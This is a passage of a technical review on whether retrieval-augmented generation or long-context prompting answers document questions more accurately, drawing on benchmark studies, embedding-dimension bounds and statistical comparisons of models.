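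A low pass rate does not show how much of the difficulty comes from length, because the medical reasoning might be just as hard with only a few pages. Separating the two requires asking the same question with the full input and again with only the relevant parts. Chroma did this in 2025 with 306 questions about past conversations from the LongMemEval benchmark. The full conversations averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the relevant parts about 300. Every model did better with the relevant parts alone. Letting models reason before answering improved results on both versions but did not close the gap. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, failed to work out how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes because it treated the dates as missing, although both were in the conversation.

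The comparison favors Chroma's product because the short version contained exactly the passages needed to answer, and a real search step would not always find them.

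## What does retrieval miss?

Retrieval can miss needed passages in four ways. It may rank the right chunk below the cutoff. It may find only some of the chunks a question needs. A chunk may have lost the title, author or heading that shows what it is about. And for some questions about a whole collection, no single chunk resembles an answer.

### The right chunk ranks too low

A system that passes only the ten top-ranked chunks to the model misses any relevant chunk ranked lower. Embedding search can miss rare strings this way. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a post from September 2024, gives the example of a user who searches a support database for "Error code TS-999". Embedding search may return passages about error codes in general and miss the one about TS-999.

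*CoRA-Bench* (Pardawala, Sukhani et al., 2026) compares how much of the needed evidence several search methods keep when given the same token budgets. On BABILong, which hides short facts in long book text, keyword search did best, keeping 84% of the facts with a budget of 32,000 tokens and 92% with 128,000. On questions based on NoLiMa, which share almost no words with the evidence, embedding search kept the evidence 91% of the time with a budget of 64,000 tokens, while keyword search kept it 47% of the time. The texts were about 128,600 tokens long, so the budget covered about half of each text, and keyword search did no better than choosing chunks at random.

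Ranking also gets harder as a collection grows. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work in which embedding search returned more false matches as the index grew, and got worse faster than methods closer to keyword search. Tests on a few hundred passages, like some in Google DeepMind's LOFT, can therefore make search look better than it would be in a large archive.

### A limit on single embeddings

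*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that some failures would remain however well an embedding model was trained. The model turns each text into one vector of *d* numbers, or dimensions. To retrieve a particular set of *k* documents, the system needs a question vector that scores those *k* above all the others.

Suppose that all vectors have length 1, and that every wanted document must outscore every unwanted one by at least 2γ, a margin that protects the ranking from noise. Any two different sets of *k* documents then need question vectors at least 2γ apart, because each set contains a document that the other must exclude. Balls of radius γ around these question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits how many there can be:

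C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*, so *d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where *n* is the number of documents and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* documents. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, making every pair retrievable takes at least 12 dimensions. Making every set of 100 retrievable takes at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. Weller and colleagues put the largest embeddings used in research at around 4,096 dimensions, and most of those used for web-scale search at under 1,000.

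The LIMIT dataset, built to test real models, has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has two right documents, all drawn from the same group of 46. Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100, while BM25 was nearly perfect. In a version containing only the 46 documents, replacing the liked items with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89% and that of an embedding model, Qwen3 Embedding, by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the original 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, answered every question correctly.

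But the theorem does not explain these failures. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly for the test instead of computing them from text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the models that failed had at least 1,024. The theorem also concerns systems that can return every possible set of documents, but real users ask for only a tiny fraction of those sets.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examines whether retrieval misses documents because of how models embed questions. The researchers kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known right documents to calculate a good vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, while the vectors that embedding models produced for the same questions rarely retrieved more than 50%. The first result is an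 upper limit, since a real system doesn't know the right documents in advance. But it shows that the right documents could usually have been retrieved from the same index if the model had embedded the question better.

Training on similar questions did not solve this. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, a version of Qwen3 Embedding retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training questions but 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, a multi-vector model, which keeps a separate vector for each token, retrieved 99.8% of the right documents for new questions after training, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3 Embedding. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such gaps by constructing a search task for which the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially.

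### Some of the evidence but not all of it

Suppose a question needs three facts from different chunks, and the search finds each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance of missing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the search finds at least one about 94% of the time. The chance of finding all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. Someone checking the results would see relevant text for almost every question, but the results for nearly four in five questions would lack at least one necessary fact.

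Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found this pattern in the 609 news articles of *MultiHop-RAG*. They cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ran an embedding search for 2,255 questions, each needing two to four facts.

| Chunks retrieved | At least one needed fact found | All needed facts found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
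| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

The 19% is about what we would expect if the search finds each fact independently. In that case, a search that finds at least one fact for 82% of questions should find all the facts for 33% of two-fact questions, 8% of three-fact questions and 1% of four-fact questions.

Banerjee and colleagues then had three models answer 50 of the questions and cite the lines they relied on. In the long-context condition, the models received every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all.

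| Model | 10 chunks | 200 chunks | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

This comparison favors long context because its input always included the right articles, while the search had to find them among all 609. The full collection would not have fit in a million-token window, so a real long-context system would also have had to choose articles. The gap between the columns therefore measures how much having to search hurts performance, and is only weak evidence of which approach is better when both start from the same documents.

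With 200 chunks, the search found all the needed facts for 90% of the 50 questions. But it then passed on about 51,000 tokens, almost as many as in the long-context condition, and accuracy was still 8 to 12 points lower than with long context. With only 50 questions, that is a difference of four to six answers.

GPT-5 answered 60% of these 50 questions correctly, even though the ten retrieved chunks contained all the needed facts for only 28%. It must therefore have answered at least 32% correctly by guessing, using knowledge from its training, or finding support in text that the benchmark doesn't count as evidence.

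A search can miss a needed fact when the question doesn't name what links that fact to the others. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, the question is which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai. According to one sentence, Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai, and according to another, Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand. The sentence about FitBand doesn't mention Mumbai, so it matches the question no better than sentences about other companies' wearables do. A system that searches again after finding the company's name has a better chance of retrieving it.

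Retrieving more chunks helps, but it gives up much of the advantage of a short input. In Banerjee and colleagues' test based on NoLiMa, the search results had to exceed 202,000 characters, about a fifth of the million-character text, to cover the evidence for two-step questions.

### Chunks cut off from their documents

Splitting a document into chunks can separate a passage from the words that show what it is about. Conti, Faysse and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage*, give the example "He became emperor in 1804." If only an earlier chunk names Napoleon, a search for him may miss the chunk containing this sentence. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence in a financial filing stating that the company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter. Without the rest of the filing, neither the search program nor the model that receives the chunk can tell which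 company or quarter the sentence refers to.

Retrieval can miss a passage whose relevance depends on another passage, and laws contain many such passages. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) gives an example in which one provision requires that police costs be reimbursed in the cases listed in paragraph 4(1), and paragraph 4(1) covers officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault. If a user asks who gets reimbursed when an officer fails to finish training, the search will tend to find paragraph 4(1), because it mentions training, and miss the reimbursement provision, which contains the answer but doesn't mention training.

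Banerjee and colleagues tested this loss with questions about scientific papers. For each question, they put the right paper among ten others and identified it as a researcher might, by an author's surname or two or three words of its title. Most paragraphs of a paper contain neither. The long-context models received all eleven papers. The retrieval systems searched the same eleven and returned three paragraphs, and one version also included the titles and abstracts of the papers those paragraphs came from. GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

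On the 38 questions whose answers were in the papers, long context beat the better retrieval version for all five models tested: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 for long context and from 0.51 to 0.57 for retrieval. Long context led by 0.05 to 0.13, depending on the model. Retrieval lost points partly because models that received the wrong paragraphs often declined to answer.

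The gap is in the same direction for all five models, but they answered the same 38 questions, and a lead of 0.05 amounts to about two answers. Retrieval also passed on only three paragraphs, and passing on more might have narrowed the gap.

Part of the loss is easy to repair by adding a paper's title to each of its paragraphs before embedding them. Banerjee and colleagues tried this in a larger test with 200 questions, where the search covered about 281 papers and returned ten paragraphs. The share of questions with all their evidence retrieved rose from 43.5% to 61.0%, and GPT-5's score on the answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61. GPT-5 scored 0.76 when given eleven whole papers, including the right one.

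### Questions that no chunk answers

A manager might ask which supplier delivers late most often. If no document states this, the system has to count late deliveries across all the records, and ten retrieved passages don't show how many other late deliveries there were.

The same problem arises whenever a question has more relevant documents than the system returns. Weller and colleagues describe QUEST, a dataset with 325,000 documents and questions such as which novels date from 1849 or are by George Sand. Each question has 20 relevant documents, so a system that returns ten can find at most half. In TREC-COVID, one of the datasets Wikum and colleagues used, the median question has 529 relevant documents, so ten results would cover less than 2% of them.

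One response is to index summaries as well as chunks. RAPTOR, described in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026), groups related chunks, summarizes each group, and repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree. A question about the main themes of a collection can then match a summary near the top. This is less useful for counting late deliveries, because the summaries are written before anyone knows which details later questions will need.

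Long-context prompting gives the model every record, if they all fit, but the model still has to find and combine the relevant ones. In Google DeepMind's 2024 test, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on QUEST when given the whole collection than when given retrieved passages, though newer models may do better.

### Measured gains from the remedies

Anthropic's method uses a language model to restore the context that chunks have lost. The model receives the whole document and one chunk, and writes 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the chunk belongs. For the revenue sentence, it would add the company's name and the quarter. The system puts this text in front of the chunk before building the embedding and keyword indexes. Anthropic tested the method on code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured how much of the relevant material was missing from the top 20 chunks.

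| Search method | Relevant material missed |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with added context | 3.7% |
| The same, plus keyword search with added context | 2.9% |
| The same, plus reranking of the top 150 chunks | 1.9% |

Together, the three remedies removed two-thirds of the misses. Anthropic designed the test and sells the model that writes the added context, so results from other groups are important.

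Jalocha and Michelsen had a model add context to every chunk of Danish and Polish laws. They tested only questions for which both keyword and embedding search had failed to rank the right passage in the top ten. With the added context, embedding search ranked the right passage in the top ten for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. The gain on ordinary questions would be much smaller, because plain search scored zero on these questions by design. The researchers examined four Polish questions that still failed with both kinds of search and found that the added text mostly paraphrased the chunk or otherwise supplied no new context.

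Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, using 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 scientific papers. Any text added to a chunk changes its embedding, so search might improve for reasons unrelated to the added text's meaning. To check, they added section headings to some chunks and headings from unrelated documents to others. They scored each search from 0 to 1 according to how much of the evidence appeared in the top ten chunks and how high it ranked.

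Where the text was cut mattered most. Cutting at section boundaries instead of at a fixed length raised the score by 0.041 on Wikipedia and 0.019 on the papers. Adding the right headings raised it by another 0.011 and 0.009, but unrelated headings did not raise the score on Wikipedia and lowered it on the papers. Adding context written by a language model, as in Anthropic's method, improved fixed-length chunks, but they still scored lower than chunks cut at section boundaries with nothing added.

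These gains are small compared with the gain Banerjee and colleagues got from adding titles to chunks. Their questions identified a paper by its author or title, so the added title often supplied information the search was missing. Added context probably helps most when questions mention something the chunks leave out.

Another method, late chunking, adds context without writing any text. The embedding model processes the whole document before the system averages the token vectors within each chunk, so each chunk's embedding reflects the text around it. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) reports that embedding chunks this way improved search across a collection by 16% to 27% on average when the chunks were single statements, and by less when they followed the document's structure. But Kuehlkamp and colleagues cite a test on questions about Covid research in which late chunking lowered the ranking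 score by 21 points on a 100-point scale. They also cite evidence that added context can worsen search within a single document, perhaps because it makes its chunks look more alike.

Reranking gave a more consistent gain, raising scores by 0.04 to 0.06 for almost every method Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried. For chunks cut at section boundaries with their headings added, the score rose from 0.413 to 0.474 on Wikipedia and from 0.125 to 0.165 on the papers.

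By contrast, choosing the five most promising sections and then searching only within them lowered the score on both collections. The papers had about 22,000 sections, and the five chosen for each question included one with evidence at most 20% of the time.

A reranker can only reorder what the first search returns. On the papers, even the best first search found only about 30% of the evidence passages in its top 50 chunks, so reranking those chunks could not have recovered the rest.

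## Which approach answers more questions correctly?

Retrieval can miss relevant evidence, and a model can overlook evidence even when it is in the context window. To compare how often these failures lead to wrong answers, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with whole documents in its window and once with retrieved chunks. Retrieval produced more correct answers in 2023, but long-context prompting has since done better on most questions whose answers are in the documents, provided that the model is strong and the documents fit in its window.

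### Models from 2023 and 2024

Xu, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models*, tested Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model with a window of about 4,000 tokens. They extended the window to 16,000 and then 32,000 tokens by further training. The questions came from seven datasets about meetings, research papers, books, stories and Wikipedia articles, with average document lengths from 4,900 to 84,800 tokens. For retrieval, they cut each document into 300-word chunks and gave the model the five ranked most relevant. Without retrieval, the model got as much of the document as fit in its window.

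| Window | Document, cut to fit | Five retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 31.6 | 36.0 |
| 16,000 tokens | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 32,000 tokens | 37.4 | 39.6 |

Each score is an average out of 100 across datasets with different scoring rules, so the scores are useful only for comparing setups. The 4,000-token model with retrieval did nearly as well as the 16,000-token model without it.

At 4,000 tokens, the model without retrieval often didn't receive the part of the document containing the answer, because the software had cut it off. This was much less of a problem at 32,000 tokens, where the average document fit in six of the seven datasets. Retrieval still helped, mainly on multi-hop questions. It raised the score from 19.1 to 26.7 on MuSiQue and from 49.5 to 53.9 on HotpotQA. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles, it lowered the score from 73.8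 to 69.6.

At the largest window, retrieving twenty chunks instead of five lowered the score from 39.6 to 38.4. The smaller Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with retrieval than without it at 32,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues attribute this to small models being worse at using retrieved chunks.

Within a year, stronger models had reversed the result. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, used nine datasets, seven with texts averaging about 7,000 words and two with texts averaging 147,000. Like Xu and colleagues, the researchers used 300-word chunks and passed five of them to the model.

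| Model | Whole document | Five retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 |

The paper's text gives margins of 7.6, 13.1 and 3.6 points, but those cover only the seven datasets with shorter texts. For Gemini, long context had its widest lead on multiple-choice questions about the very long texts, where the model scored 85.6% with the whole text and 51.1% with retrieved chunks. Long context now also did better on multi-hop questions, such as those in MuSiQue, where Gemini scored 40.2 with the whole document and 26.6 with chunks.

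The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, which did better with retrieval on the two datasets with very long texts. Its window of 16,000 tokens held only a small part of each text.

The two approaches gave identical answers, right or wrong, to 63% of the questions, so the difference in scores comes from the other 37%. The researchers sorted the questions that the model could not answer from the chunks into four main groups. Some needed several searches, each based on the result of the one before. Others were too general to make a good query, or too long and complicated for the search program. In the last group, the text only implied the answer. For example, a reader might ask what caused the shadow behind a spaceship when the passage that reveals the cause doesn't mention the shadow.

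Five chunks are also very little text. When the researchers passed on more than 50, retrieval scored about as well as long context.

### LaRA

The most detailed comparison is *LaRA*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to test eleven models from 2024 on 2,326 questions. They chose novels, financial reports and research papers that nearly filled a context window of 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, so that no answer was lost by cutting text to fit. They also replaced the characters' names in the novels to make it harder for models to answer from memory.

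The retrieval system combined keyword and embedding search and passed on five chunks of 600 tokens each. GPT-4o graded the answers against reference answers.

The questions cover four tasks. A location question asks for a fact stated in one sentence or paragraph. A reasoning question requires an inference or a calculation, such as working out a figure from a financial report. A comparison question requires information from two separate parts of the document. The fourth task uses questions that the document seems to answer but doesn't, so the right response is to abstain.

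The table gives the average lead of long-context prompting over retrieval in percentage points. A minus sign means that retrieval was ahead.

| Task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +0.1 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparison | +15.2 | +14.3 |
| Abstention | −10.4 | −22.4 |
| Average of the four | +2.4 | −3.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the bottom row that retrieval's advantage grows as documents get longer. But most of retrieval's lead at 128,000 tokens comes from one model, Mistral Nemo, which scored 15.2% with whole documents and 53.3% with retrieval. Without it, retrieval's average lead falls from 3.7 points to 0.2.

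The abstention questions also make up a quarter of the average. On the three tasks whose answers are in the document, long-context prompting led retrieval by 2.6 points at 128,000 tokens, or by about 6.5 excluding Mistral Nemo. LaRA is therefore evidence that retrieval helped these models abstain, but not that it helped most of them find more answers in long documents.

The results for individual models, averaged over the four tasks, show how much depends on the model's strength.

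| Model | Whole, 32,000 | RAG, 32,000 | Whole, 128,000 | RAG, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.4% | 68.2% | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.8% | 70.0% | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.1% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 60.6% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.7% | 69.2% | 53.7% | 60.4% |
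| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed | 69.6% | 67.1% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.0% | 62.6% | 48.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 49.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 37.1% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 53.3% |

At 128,000 tokens, the four models that were best at reading whole documents all did better that way than with retrieval. The other seven did better with retrieval or about equally well both ways. Scores also varied less between models with retrieval, ranging from 49% to 66%, compared with 15% to 74% with whole documents.

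Long context helped the strongest models most on comparison questions. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it beat retrieval by 24 or 25 points at 128,000 tokens. Li and colleagues examined retrieval's failures and found that some questions described one side of the comparison in detail but barely mentioned the other, so the search returned only one of the two passages. Other questions described the comparison in abstract terms that resembled neither passage.

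With whole documents, the same three models also scored 9 to 20 points higher on reasoning questions and 5 to 7 points higher on location questions. Li and colleagues suggest that text outside the main passage can support the inference on reasoning questions.

Long-context prompting had a larger lead on papers and financial reports than on novels. It was less accurate when the answer was near the middle of the document, while the answer's position had no clear effect on retrieval. In a separate test, Qwen 2.5 72B kept improving as it received more chunks, while the 7B version peaked at an intermediate number. Giving the strong models only five chunks may therefore have limited their accuracy.

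### Whole novels

LaRA's documents stop at 128,000 tokens. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes up to a million, with 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones more than 320,000. The researchers removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. In a later check without the books, no model scored above 11.7%.

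The study compared three methods. The simplest searched once and gave the model three chunks of 512 tokens each. In the second, the model wrote its own search queries, up to eight per question. The third put the whole novel in the model's context window. The table shows results for models with million-token windows, all released in 2025.

| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
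|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate on novels of every length, despite its low recall score on MRCR at a million tokens. Having the whole book barely improved GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, so a large context window alone was not enough to make a model answer more questions correctly.

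The one-search system was weak because it gave the model only three chunks, about 1,500 tokens, or less than 1% of an average novel. Every model using it scored between 43% and 53%. On two-thirds of the questions, the models were either all right or all wrong, which suggests that the search results mattered more than the model. A better search would probably have narrowed the gap.

Across all the models, long context averaged 27.7%, below both single-search and repeated-search retrieval, because Du, Hu and colleagues counted a question as wrong whenever the novel did not fit in the model's context window. When the novel did fit, long context beat single search by an average of 10.9 points and repeated search by 4.4.

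### Three machine manuals

In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to everyday office use. They asked 162 safety questions about a manual milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a collaborative robot. Engineering and safety experts had approved the reference answers. Some questions, such as what happens if a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit is 200, required combining passages.

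The three manuals totaled about 248,000 tokens, which fit in the 400,000-token context windows of the two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. The retrieval systems used either embedding-based semantic search or keyword search, and sent the model about 8,500 tokens in total. GPT-5 Pro graded the answers.

| Model | All three manuals | Semantic search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.9% | 67.3% | 62.3% |
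| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.4% | 63.6% | 59.3% |

Across both models, long-context prompting answered 73.1% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for semantic search. Nano, the weaker model, answered only five more questions correctly with all the manuals in its prompt than mini did with semantic search.

Both approaches were tested on the same questions, so the researchers could compare their answers in pairs, one for each combination of question and model. Based on the percentages, both approaches were right in 185 of the 324 pairs and both were wrong in 60. Those pairs do not help decide which approach is better. In the other 79 pairs, known as discordant pairs, only one approach was right. Long context was right in 52 of them and semantic search in 27.

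If the approaches were equally good, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and the expected split would be about even. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

χ² = (52 − 27)² / (52 + 27) = 625 / 79 ≈ 7.9.

This gives a *p*-value of 0.0049. If the approaches were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 200 such tests. A standard correction for using whole counts raises the *p*-value to 0.0069.

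The calculation assumes that the 324 pairs are independent, but each question appears twice, once for each model. If the two models had always succeeded and failed together, the test would effectively contain only 162 pairs, the statistic would be about 4.0, and the *p*-value would be close to 0.05. The correct *p*-value lies somewhere between 0.0049 and that figure, so long context's lead is probably real, but less certain than the original calculation implies.

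In the 27 pairs that went the other way, the model answered incorrectly with all three manuals in its window but correctly from a few retrieved passages. Adding the rest of the manuals can therefore cause the model to miss some questions it would otherwise get right, even when it increases the total number of correct answers.

The grading was also flawed because some reference answers relied on information missing from the manuals' text, and in those cases the grader marked justified abstentions as wrong. An approach that abstained more often would have lost more points, although Hamilton and colleagues write that the flaw affected all the approaches equally. Long context was more accurate but also cost much more per question.

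### Noise and reading skill

Two other studies from 2026 add less to the comparison than their size suggests. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) compared long context, retrieval and a hybrid of the two, using K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a million-token window. It varied the number of documents from 5 to 100 and the share of noise from zero to 75%, and collected more than 7,160 answers.

On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, the hybrid had an F1 score of 0.050, long context 0.048 and retrieval 0.035. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. No answer in the study matched its reference exactly, according to the study because the model wrote wordy, multi-step answers. A long correct answer also gets a low F1 score, so the ranking may reflect answer length as well as correctness.

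The study also measured hallucination, meaning unsupported content in the answers. On HotpotQA, the rate was 10.3% with retrieval and 12.3% with long context, but accuracy was about the same. On MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about several documents, the rate was 20% to 33% for every approach and did not rise steadily with noise.

*LongR* compared retrieval with long context on LongBench v2, a set of 503 difficult multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 33.0% with the full text and 34.6% with retrieved passages. The difference is about eight questions. The comparison was also uneven, because the model used its reasoning mode only with the full text.

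The paper's main subject is a method for training a model to read better. The model receives the full text and learns to quote passages from it while reasoning. During training, it earns a reward for correct answers and another for useful quotations. A second model calculates the reward for quoting a passage *s*, given the question *x* and the document *c*:

*r* = 1 − *L*(*s* | *x*, *c*) / *L*(*s*),

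where *L* is the second model's average surprise at each token of the passage. A specific fact that is hard to predict without the document earns a reward close to 1. A commonplace sentence earns less, because it was already easy to predict.

The trained model scored 36.2% with the full text. A control trained with the same instruction to quote, but without the reward for quotations, scored 31.8%. Rewarding good quotations therefore raised the score by 4.4 points, compared with a 1.6-point difference between full text and retrieval for the standard model. The researchers did not give retrieved passages to their trained model, so they did not measure whether better reading skills would also improve results with retrieval.

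Three systems that search repeatedly scored about 28%, but they ran on different 7B models, so the low scores may come from the models rather than the repeated searching.

### Patient records and card agreements

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested question-answering systems on patient records from a Munich hospital. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years, and the patients had a median of 55 documents each. Two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior specialist settled disagreements. The final set had 469 questions about 100 patients. All the systems used the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

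| Method | Agreement with experts, Munich | Agreement with experts, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 71.5% | 79.2% |
| Repeated search with reranking | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Full record | 75.8% | 74.1% |

In Munich, using the full record did better than a single search and as well as the more elaborate one. The second set of results covers 89 questions about 20 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database of English-language critical-care records. There the full record came last, but the differences are within the margin of error. An agent with specialized medical instructions and tools beat all three methods in both sets of results.

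The software filled the context window with the newest documents first, so the "full record" left out the oldest documents for patients with very long records. From the shortest to the longest records, agreement with the experts fell by 19.6 points with the full record, 16.9 with repeated search and 26.5 with a single search, but the group with the longest records had only ten patients.

The hardest questions required applying medical criteria to evidence from several documents and dates. On these, answers based on the full record and answers based on repeated search each agreed with the experts about 55% of the time, compared with 49% for a single search. Moll and colleagues also cite an earlier study of hospital patients, which found that retrieval and long context performed equally well at 128,000 tokens.

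Part of the advantage of repeated search may come from reading more text. Banerjee and colleagues cite controlled comparisons in which a well-tuned single search matched elaborate pipelines when both had the same token budget.

*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) also found that selecting past episodes, alone or in a hybrid method, generally made small models more accurate than supplying the full history did, even when the evidence was far back in that history. The paper tested four open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic dialogues based on patient records. Larger models might not show the same pattern.

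*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested numerical questions about credit card agreements. The model's answer was within 0.2% of the correct figure 75.5% of the time with the full agreement and 72.9% of the time with retrieval. The retrieval system merged 30 keyword results with 30 embedding results, then gave the model eight chunks of 900 tokens. After examining the errors, the researchers traced the lower accuracy mainly to contract details missing from the retrieved text. A single missing fee or exception can make a calculation wrong, so even a fairly thorough search like this one carries some risk.

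### Which questions favor which approach

*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), a review of the field, says that long context generally works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and that retrieval generally works better when the evidence is sparse, if the search is accurate. Results on LaRA's comparison questions support the first claim. The second fits the results for the weaker models tested in LaRA, but the strongest models found even single facts more reliably in whole documents than through retrieval, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on Natural Questions in Google DeepMind's LOFT test.

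The table covers documents that fit in the model's context window. Larger collections need a search step whatever the type of question. The first four rows are based on more than one study, and the other five on one study each.

| Questions | More accurate approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing or combining facts from different places | Long context, with models from 2024 on | Several studies: *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, Li and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues, Lee and colleagues |
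| Questions about very long texts, including novels | Long context, with strong models | Two studies: *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, Du, Hu and colleagues |
| Finding one fact, with a strong model | Long context | Two studies, both of 2024 models: Li and colleagues, Lee and colleagues |
| Long inputs, with a small or weak model | Retrieval | Two studies: Li and colleagues, *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* |
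| Safety questions about machine manuals | Long context | One study: Hamilton and colleagues |
| Calculations from credit card agreements | Long context, by 2.6 points | One study: *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* |
| Cancer patients' histories | No clear difference between long context and repeated search | One study, with two sets of records: Moll and colleagues |
| Listing several answers from a collection | Retrieval | One study of a 2024 model: Lee and colleagues |
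| Questions that the document does not answer | Retrieval | One study of 2024 models: Li and colleagues |

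## Why do comparisons disagree?

Long-context prompting has outperformed retrieval in most tests of strong models, but not all. On one set of claims in *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews against the reviewed papers, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.904 with retrieved passages and 0.866 with the whole paper.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, tabulated nine earlier studies with contradictory findings. Xu and colleagues found that retrieval helped a large Llama 2 model at every window size. The paper introducing the LongBench benchmark reported that retrieval helped a model with a 4,000-token window but not models with 16,000- or 32,000-token windows. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* found that long context did better in almost every case. The studies also disagreed about whether passing on more chunks helps. Most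 used a few datasets with around 200 questions each, and none tried a search method that did more than rank chunks.

### A larger test without the questions models already know

Li, Cao and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 12 datasets. They first had GPT-4o answer all 19,188 questions without documents and removed those it got right, which left 13,628. Only 34% of the questions from Natural Questions remained, compared with 98% of those from QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers.

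The filter counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so a question stayed in the test if GPT-4o answered it correctly but in different words. The filter also removed none of the 2,725 multiple-choice questions in QuALITY, although blind guessing among four options should get about a quarter of them right. GPT-4o may have declined to guess.

To choose a search method, the researchers tried six on a smaller sample of 1,564 filtered questions.

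| Search method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Embedding search (Contriever) | 20.1% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 20.4% |
| Embedding search (OpenAI) | 21.6% |
| Tree of summaries leading to chunks (LlamaIndex) | 30.1% |
| Windows of a few sentences (LlamaIndex) | 35.5% |
| RAPTOR, which retrieves summaries as well as chunks | 38.5% |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo changed each of the three rechecked results by less than a point, so the search method mattered far more than the choice between these two models.

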